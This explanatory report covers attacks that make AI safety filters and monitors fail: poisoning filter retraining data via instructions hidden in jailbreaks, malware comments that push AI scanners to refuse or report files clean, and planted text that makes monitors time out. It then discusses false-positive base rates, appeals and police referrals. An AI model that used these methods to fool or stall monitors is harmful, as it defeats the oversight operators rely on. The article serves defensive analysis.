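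Two existing defences against jailbreaks made the white-box attack less successful, but with either in place, the filters caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. Users have a simpler remedy because the inserted text is in their own files. Zhang and colleagues advise people who see many refusals to inspect what their software actually sends. Comparing the template with a clean copy would reveal the change.

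An operator that sees only the combined request cannot tell which words the user typed. In its records, the account holder appears to have written the whole request, so an attack meant only to deny service could lead to an accusation against them. Software that labels the template, the user's words and any attached documents separately would help a reviewer trace the flagged text to its source.

### Poisoned training data

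Outsiders may also be able to influence what a filter learns. Developers retrain their filters when new jailbreaks appear, but at first they have only a few examples of each. In a method called Rapid Response, they can ask a language model to write many variants of those examples, label all the variants as unsafe, and train the filter on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards.

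Huang, Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit the step in which a model writes the variants. The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains instructions for that model. If the model follows them, it produces harmless text of a kind the attacker has chosen. That text enters the training data labelled as unsafe, and the filter learns to flag similar material. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's harmless examples or to the labels.

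The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4 on 6,000 examples, half of them variants of jailbreaks and half ordinary conversations. To poison 1% of this data, they had to alter only 18 of the 900 jailbreaks used to generate the variants. The retrained filter flagged 100% of multiple-choice questions, 98% of questions about professional law, and at least 95% of questions that mentioned ChatGPT when each was the target. A filter retrained on clean data flagged almost no questions in any of the formats tested.

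The false alarms stayed largely within the targeted group. The filter aimed at ChatGPT flagged fewer than 20% of questions that mentioned Claude. Across five targeted subjects, the average false-positive rate was 77.8% in the chosen subject and 4.7% in the others. Some subjects were harder to target, and the rate for high-school biology reached only 47%.

The effect on general traffic is less clear. The paper's introduction reports a false-positive rate of up to 88% on a broad range of harmless requests when 1% of the training data is poisoned. Its detailed results show rates of 39% to 50% on four collections of ordinary requests when 5% is poisoned, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a clean filter. The 39% to 50% range is safer to use because the detailed results support it.

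Narrow attacks may be more useful to an attacker because operators are less likely to notice them. For example, a company could try to make a chatbot refuse every question about a competitor. If few users mention the competitor, the filter's overall false-positive rate will barely change. Another version of the attack produced false negatives instead, and the filter missed up to 96% of harmful requests when the attacker added a reference to a chosen harmless subject.

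Huang, Chang and colleagues tested the attack in a laboratory, not on a live service. They used Google's Gemini models to write the variants because GPT and Claude models refused the task. Supplying 2% of a real developer's collection could be easy or hard, depending on how many new jailbreaks the developer gathers and from whom.

### Controlling what the filter learns from

A developer can check submitted jailbreaks for hidden instructions before using them. When the researchers had another model do this, it missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 poisoned jailbreaks to get 18 past the check. For the hardest kind, the model missed 24.1%, so about 75 submissions would be enough. Limiting how many examples the developer accepts from one source would therefore make the check much more useful,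 though an attacker could spread submissions over many accounts.

Replacing the model that writes the variants worked better. With a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions embedded in its input, false alarms on professional law fell from 98% to zero. However, the attack used fixed, handwritten instructions, and Huang, Chang and colleagues expect an adaptive attacker to do considerably better. Other researchers have already defeated this defence in other settings.

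Neither test included checking the variants. A poisoned variant may be an ordinary question about contract law, which a person or a second model could recognise as harmless before it entered the training data as an unsafe example. Such a check would be less effective against the version that causes false negatives only if the checker also overlooked harmless-looking text there.

Before releasing a new filter, a developer can also run it and the old one on the same recorded traffic and look at the requests that only the new filter flags. If most of those requests concern one company or subject, the developer should investigate why. This check does not require guessing the target in advance, but the recorded traffic must include enough requests of the affected kind.

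### Malware that makes an AI scanner refuse

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. A malware author controls everything in the file, including comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. An attack that relies on a refusal works as follows:

1. The scanner extracts text from the file, including the comments, and asks a language model whether the file is malicious.
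2. The comments contain what looks like a request for help with a forbidden subject, such as nuclear weapons.
3. The model, or a safety filter around it, refuses to continue.
4. The scanner receives no verdict, and its software has to decide what to do with the file.

The refusal is a false alarm, because nobody wants an answer about weapons. It causes the malware scanner to produce a false negative only if the software lets the file through at the last step.

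Malware authors also use a more direct method, planting text that tells the model the file is harmless. This is an attempt at evasion rather than a forced false alarm, but the same files may use both. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a survey by Cisco's security research group Talos, traces the practice to a script from January 2025 with a comment that falsely described it as a harmless calculation. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes another early example, a sample containing text written for an AI analyst, which someone uploaded to a public malware-scanning site in June 2025. Parts of the sample's code did not work, so it may have been a trial.

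The Hades attacks of June 2026 combined planted text with real, circulating malware. The attackers published malicious versions of packages on PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python software. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files in 19 packages in the first wave, and SecurityWeek reported at least 29 affected packages in a second wave on 8 June. Many of the packages were tools for biology research. The malware stole passwords and access keys from programmers' computers.

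According to SC Media, the security company Socket found text about biological and nuclear weapons at the start of the malicious code and thought it was probably meant to make a model refuse to analyze the code. StepSecurity, another security company, describes instructions for models to ignore the code below them and report the package as clean. The two accounts suggest that the attackers would have accepted either a refusal or a false report that the package was clean.

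In August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET reported a similar attempt, which it named GuardBreaker. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon in a script used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install software that would download more malware. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that the group usually attacks transport and energy organisations and has passed targets on to the Russian military hackers known as Sandworm.

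The comment suggests that UAC-0099 expected its targets to use AI scanners. The group had taken similar precautions before, checking whether common malware-analysis tools were running on a computer. ESET also describes a package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would reach its input limit before it reached the malicious code.

### Attempts and successes

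| Case | Intended effect | Published evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Hades, June 2026 | A refusal or a "clean" verdict | No scanner named as fooled |
| GuardBreaker, August 2026 | A refusal | No scanner named as fooled |
| Talos survey, October 2026 | Any influence on AI analysis | About 35% of test runs with the best techniques |

Malicious Hades packages did reach PyPI, but that does not show that the planted text helped. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six of them within 30 minutes of publication. It cites a different warning sign, the unusual software the attackers used to upload the packages. The quick response shows that planted text does not prevent detection in general, but it does not test how a language model would have reacted to the text.

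*Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's assessment that poorly designed systems might refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before the model gets to the malware. Socket called the method "not a magical bypass" because other kinds of detection still work. Scanners can search for known patterns, measure how scrambled the code is, or run the program in isolation and watch what it does, all without following instructions in comments.

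Of these cases, only the Talos survey includes a measured success rate. It covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, but the effect was inconsistent. Talos counts any malware with text meant to influence automated analysis, so the 35% is not a refusal rate. It is also not the share of malware that escaped detection, since a product with other checks might still have caught the file.

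A 35% chance is worth taking for an attacker when adding a comment takes almost no effort. A defender can reduce it by asking several different models. If three models each had a 35% chance of being swayed and erred independently, all three would be swayed only about 4% of the time. But their errors will probably overlap, because text that sways one model may sway the others.

Malware like GuardBreaker still seems to be uncommon, more an early sign than a widespread threat. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples that involved AI in some way, including many with no planted text. Only 12 had appeared on devices that run Cortex XDR, a security product from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions. However, one company's customers are not a complete sample.

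### Treating a file's text as evidence

Fetterman recommends building scanners to treat text inside a sample "as evidence, never as instruction". A scanner can pass the file to the model in a separate, clearly marked field and ask the model to report any instructions in the file without following them. This helps, but it cannot be the only protection because, as ESET points out, current language models cannot dependably separate instructions they should trust from material they should only examine. A safety filter may also react to a forbidden subject wherever it appears, even if the model correctly treats the text as part of a file.

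Deleting comments before analysis is not a full solution either. A commenter on Schneier's post noted that attackers can put words elsewhere in a program, such as in variable names. Deletion would also destroy evidence. Ordinary software rarely has a reason to address an AI analyst, so a planted message is itself suspicious, and Talos searches for such messages to find new malware.

Fetterman argues that the planted text is always detectable because it has to be readable. A search for known phrases will find comments that attackers copy word for word, as they did in the nine scripts, but it will miss new wording. A search for anything that resembles an instruction will also flag harmless files, such as test data for AI filters. A match should therefore lead to further examination rather than an automatic verdict of malware.

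The scanner's design can also limit how much damage a misled model does. ESET advises against giving any one language model sole authority to declare code safe. If a model can add suspicion to a file but cannot cancel another detector's warning, a comment claiming the file is clean helps the attacker much less.

### When a check gives no answer

Besides causing refusals, attackers can make a check fail by slowing the monitor down instead of fooling it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used planted text to make a monitor write such a long analysis that a single check took more than 12 minutes. An operator can cap the time but must then decide what happens when a check reaches the limit.

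Zhou and colleagues measured the consequences by testing an AI agent on a mock shopping website. A monitor had 30 seconds to review each action before the agent took it. The researchers tried ten tasks under each rule.

| | Timed-out checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 5 of 10 |
| Attack, late checks count as approval | 17 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, late checks count as refusal | 34 | 3 of 10 |

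When late checks counted as approval, the agent filled in payment details and submitted a payment that the monitor had not reviewed. When they counted as refusal, the system blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The test had only ten tasks, so the differences in how many were completed could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either rule. But the two rules help different attackers.

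| If a check fails, the system | Who can exploit it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the material through | A malware author, or someone with a harmful request | Make the check fail on their own material |
| Blocks the material | A competitor, or anyone who wants to disrupt a service | Make the check fail on somebody else's material |
| Holds it for another check | Someone who wants to cause delays or overwhelm reviewers | Make many checks fail |

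Letting a file through when the model refuses to analyze it is the worst choice for a malware scanner, because the attacker controls the whole file and can try as many versions as needed to trigger a refusal. If the scanner blocks or holds the file instead, the planted request for weapons help only draws attention to it.

Blocking makes sabotage possible, though. Many software projects accept contributions from strangers, so an attacker could add alarming text to an innocent project to make scanners reject it. An attacker could do the same to a document that several people edit, or to an email that an AI assistant reads for its owner. This is harder than putting text in one's own malware, because the attacker has to get the text into the victim's material, but it may not be much harder for public projects and incoming email.

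Holding the material for another check is usually safest when a mistake would do serious harm and a delay would do little, as with a new software package. ESET says that missing output should trigger further checks, so the software has to record a refusal, a crash or a timeout as an unfinished check rather than a clean result. The next check should work differently from the one that failed. A similar model may refuse the same text again, whereas running the file in isolation does not depend on what its comments say.

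The extra checks also keep reviewers from being overwhelmed. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 files that all cause refusals, and a person needs five minutes to review each. That would take about 83 hours. If other automated methods settled 95% of the cases, 50 files would remain, or about four hours of work. ESET warns that attackers could push AI systems towards actions that need human review and exploit the delay. Limiting how many files one source can submit would help, as would a separate queue for urgent cases.

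Time limits need similar care when many users share a monitor. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tests, one poisoned document kept a shared monitor busy while other agents waited about two minutes. A separate time limit for each user or document would keep one source from using up all of the monitor's time. Filtering out the planted text beforehand is less promising. A standard detector of hidden instructions scored the text close to zero because it read like an ordinary safety analysis.

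An agent that reads web pages and makes payments can follow different rules for different actions when a monitor check fails. If a check on a harmless page view times out, the operator might let the agent continue and examine the record later. A payment or a command that deletes files should wait until a check succeeds or a person approves it. An attacker can still delay the payment, but cannot get it through by making the monitor fail.

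## Deciding what a flag may lead to

The harm from a forced false alarm depends on how the operator responds. The same planted material may lead to a refused answer, a closed account or a report to the police.

An accident at Google shows how much harm a flag can do. A father in San Francisco, whom news reports call Mark, had photographed his toddler's genitals for a doctor. Google's system for detecting abuse images flagged the photos, and in February 2021 the company disabled his account and reported him. He lost his emails, contacts, phone plan and pictures of his son's first years, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Gizmodo reports that the police served search warrants for everything in the account, including internet searches and location data. They concluded that no crime had occurred, and had closed the case by the time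 Mark learned of it.

EFF, a US digital-rights group, describes a similar case in Houston, where the police also cleared the father. Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent it the police finding and the *New York Times* asked about the case. Prokos and colleagues say companies often ban the people they report, even when investigators find that the match was a mistake.

A planted picture that fooled both the monitor and the reviewers could put its target through the same ordeal as the two fathers, though nobody framed either of them. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of abuse material in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (IAPP, 2022). The totals don't separate out mistaken closures. Jasper wrote for Google in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*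 (2022) that the company tries to minimise the risk of suspending someone wrongly.

### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That gives 9 true flags and 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

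πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate (the share of all traffic that is really harmful), t is the share of harmful material that the monitor catches, and f is its false-positive rate.

Suppose the operator runs another check on everything the monitor flags. This check catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the monitor's.

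| | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Monitor and second check | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| Both, with one planted input that passes both | 8.1 | 6 | 57% |
| Both, with 500 planted inputs that pass both | 8.1 | 505 | 1.6% |

The second check makes the flags far more reliable, but it raises the average number of harmful exchanges the operator misses from 1 to 1.9. If the operator closed an account for every confirmed flag, nearly four in ten closures would still be wrong. The improvement also depends on the second check making its mistakes independently of the monitor. If it learned from the same examples as the monitor and repeated a fifth of the monitor's mistakes, 100 false flags would survive and only 7.5% of the flags would be right.

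Real base rates can be even lower. Microsoft told the European Commission that it identified about 26,000 abuse images and videos among the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024, or fewer than three in a million. The true number is higher if Microsoft missed some. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would have wrongly flagged about 4.8 million of those items.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of inputs that an attacker has chosen. The 0.05% rate for ordinary traffic does not apply to these inputs, because an attacker with a copy of the monitor can test each one and plant only those that work.

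Planting 500 inputs would be easy to notice, since confirmed flags would jump from 13 to 513. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025), the company's report on scanning private messages, describes an alert that sends high-volume clusters of matches for review. Such an alert could catch one forged picture sent to hundreds of people. But framing a single person would take only one or two flags, which would barely change the operator's statistics.

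### What happens on appeal

Companies rarely publish how often they penalise innocent people, but some publish how often they reverse a decision. The Meta figures below cover images and videos in private conversations that included an EU user, and the Anthropic figures cover banned accounts.

| | Penalised | Appealed | Reversed | Reversed, as share of appeals | Reversed, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
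| Meta, 2023 | 3.6 million | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% | 0.32% |
| Meta, 2024 | 1.5 million | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |

Meta's 0.12% is an overturn rate, although the European Commission lists it as an error rate. It leaves out people who were wrongly flagged but did not appeal, and those whose appeals wrongly failed. Meta's reviewers audit only daily samples of the matches, so they would not have found all the other mistakes. If the unappealed items had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 35,000 of the 1.5 million would have been mistakes, rather than 1,800. That estimate is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, though some may give up or feel too ashamed to argue.

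Anthropic's ban figures are even harder to interpret. They cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company does not offer service, so they do not measure any monitor's accuracy.

Few successful appeals could mean that a company makes few mistakes, or that its appeals process rarely finds them. Google reinstated 19 accounts after 216 appeals in 2024, while Yubo, a social app for young people, reinstated none after 31 appeals. The Commission could not draw conclusions from such differences because the companies did not explain why they had reinstated accounts.

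Outside review is difficult too. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, covers a year of disputes brought by users in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needed to review their decisions.

### When an AI company calls the police

OpenAI's best-known decision on a flag was not to tell the police about a ChatGPT account that its automated system had flagged for possible violence in June 2025. Staff reviewed the conversations and banned the account. The Peak, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that several employees had urged the company's leaders to tell the police. In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old user, the suspect, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged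 Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, and would now refer the same account to the police. O'Leary also disclosed that the suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the suspect's name. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack.

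The second account also shows a limit of bans, which is that a determined person can open another account. Someone banned by mistake cannot easily replace ten years of photographs, so closing an account may harm an innocent user more than it hinders a dangerous one.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the newer policy. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context and may dismiss them, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a method and a time.

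OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but outsiders cannot tell how many were right without outcomes for all of them. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not said whether the report will include these figures.

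One case that OpenAI cited is still in dispute. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI told the FBI about chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. They released him in August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether he was, for example, answering a question or continuing a story.

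The law gives companies some discretion here. US companies must report the abuse images they find to NCMEC. But *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, explains that US and Canadian privacy law permits companies to give the authorities personal information in an emergency without requiring them to.

Strict criteria for a message's content protect people whose fiction or angry remarks set off a monitor by accident. They protect much less against framing, because a forger can supply a target, a method and a time. To protect someone from a forged threat, the operator needs evidence about who wrote it.

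### What human review can settle

A reviewer can quickly dismiss a forged kitten picture, but Mark's pictures did show a naked child and were innocent because of why he took them. Google's staff looked at the flagged photo and still did not restore his account. OpenAI's reviewers could read the suspect's conversations but had to guess what the person would do next.

Review also matters more for some monitors than for others. Google's reviewers confirmed nearly all of its hash matches in 2024, but Yubo's moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its system flagged as grooming. New tools for finding previously unknown abuse images also need people to check their flags. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), one company testing OpenAI's image classifier confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, and another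 banned the user in only one in four flagged cases. Some of the remaining flags may have concerned known abuse images or lesser violations, but an operator that closed accounts on these flags alone would probably have wrongly punished many people.

Reviewers have to see private material, much of it innocent. If people reviewed every flag in the earlier example, they would read 500 harmless exchanges to find nine harmful ones. With the second automated check, they would read five harmless exchanges to find about eight harmful ones. The second check also saves labour. At five minutes per flag, a service with a billion exchanges a day would need about 5,300 reviewers working eight hours a day with the monitor alone, and about 140 with both checks.

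A review of one flagged item can expand to the rest of a person's account. EFF says that Google's employees looked through Mark's entire collection of family photographs. But limiting reviewers to the flagged item would sometimes hurt the people the limit was meant to protect, because more context can clear them. An operator could have reviewers start with the flagged item and the material around it, and require a second person's approval before anyone looks at the rest of the account. Reviewers would then take longer to discover a real pattern of abuse.

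Reviewers protect people against forged flags only if they can disagree with the monitor. A reviewer who sees hundreds of correct flags a day may start to approve every flag by habit. An operator can measure this by slipping known false alarms into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The operator should include material that researchers designed to fool the monitor, since accidental mistakes may look quite different from forged flags.

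### Checks that fail in different ways, and evidence of authorship

A second check helps little if the same planted material triggers both, which is why Apple planned a different, secret hash for images. For text, the second check could use a different kind of evidence, such as whether the account's earlier activity fits the alleged plan. An attacker would then have to forge a history as well as a message. But people with no suspicious history also commit crimes, so this check will miss some of them.

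The operator should also find out how the material reached the account. It can separate the user's own words from templates and documents, and check whether a phone automatically uploaded a picture that somebody had sent. A login from an unfamiliar device an hour before the flag would suggest that someone else was using the account. If the operator contacts the police, it should hand over this information with the full exchange, including the model's replies and any attached documents.

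None of this is conclusive, because an attacker who has stolen a password may be able to make planted text look typed, and a guilty person can claim that somebody else planted it. Keeping such records also means collecting more information about everyone. Short retention limits the privacy risk, but the records have to be kept long enough for an innocent person to use them. Meta keeps data about an appeal for 195 days, while the police investigated Mark for nearly ten months. An operator could keep routine records briefly and preserve them for longer only when it closes an account or makes a report.

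### Notice and appeal

People can correct a mistake only if they know about it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, says that users can appeal a penalty by email. It also says that the company "may" notify them of the penalty and the reasons for it, which does not guarantee an explanation in every case.

An attacker can learn from a detailed notice which attempt failed and why, and a suspect who is warned early could destroy evidence or threaten a victim. The operator can therefore name the rule and identify the message or file but withhold the score and the threshold. If the police ask for secrecy, the operator can delay the notice until a fixed date and then reconsider whether secrecy is still necessary.

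An appeal is of little use if the same team reviews the same evidence, so someone new should handle it. That person should consider where the flagged material came from as well as whether it breaks a rule. New evidence should reopen a case even after a final decision. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a banned user quotes a support message saying that staff could not reopen a final decision, even if the company had made it before a "broader fix". This is only one person's account. When an operator repairs a faulty monitor, it can easily search for the people the fault affected without waiting for them to appeal.

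A police finding that no crime occurred should also trigger a new review. The company would not have to restore the account, since its rules can be stricter than the law, but if it doesn't, it should have to say which rule the person broke. In the meantime, it could let the person download mail and photographs that nobody has flagged.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Some AI companies already use graded penalties. Anthropic lists warnings, changes to the user's prompt and account restrictions as responses to sexual harms against children, with bans for severe or repeated abuse. In November 2026, OpenAI added a warning to ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT removes the conversation, directs the person to sources of help and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account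 closure or a report to the authorities.

A rule that counts repeated violations is weak against planted inputs, as Apple's match threshold is. Three flags from one shared document are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The operator should therefore check that the flags came from separate sources or separate occasions before increasing a penalty.

| Response | Evidence to require | Cost if the flag is wrong | Cost of waiting |
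|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | One score above the threshold | A refused question | A harmful answer reaches the user |
| Warn the user or pause the account for a day | A second check that uses different evidence | A day without the service | More attempts |
| Close the account | Human review, and evidence that the account holder wrote or knowingly sent the material | Lost records and contacts | Continued misuse |
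| Report a threat to the police | Human review of the full exchange, and signs of serious harm | An investigation or an arrest | Somebody may be hurt or killed |

The last row does not fully apply to abuse images, because the law may require the company to report them before it knows how they reached the account. The company can still say in its report what it does not know, and can restrict the account temporarily instead of closing it.

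An urgent threat to life may also justify a report on weaker evidence than a permanent ban. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, c the harm of acting on a false flag, and m the harm of failing to act on a true one. Acting does less harm on average when

p > c / (c + m).

If wrongly closing an account is as bad as leaving a harmful user's account open, the operator should close the account only when p, the probability that the flag is correct, is above 50%. If missing a real attack is 99 times as bad as investigating an innocent person, the operator should report the user when p is above 1%. These comparisons are moral judgements, and the thresholds assume that acting would prevent the harm.

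By that standard, the operator in the earlier example should report all 513 confirmed flags after the planting attack, even though 505 of them are false. Doing so is what an attacker would want, and it could delay help for real victims. Swedish police ran a national operation in 2023 to work through NCMEC reports that they had not prioritised, some dating from 2018. The operator should therefore estimate p for each case from the evidence about who wrote the material, rather than use the average for all flags.

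Being too cautious about acting on flags can also harm people. The European Commission says that EU countries identified thousands of abused children between 2022 and 2024, although many of the national figures include children whom the police found without any report from a company. It concluded that there was not enough data to determine whether the benefits of scanning private messages outweighed the harm to users' rights, but saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. If a child is still being abused, a week's delay in reviewing a flag can mean another week of abuse. An operator can shorten that delay by reviewing cases with signs of current danger first, and by blocking the flagged material immediately while it decides what to do about the account.
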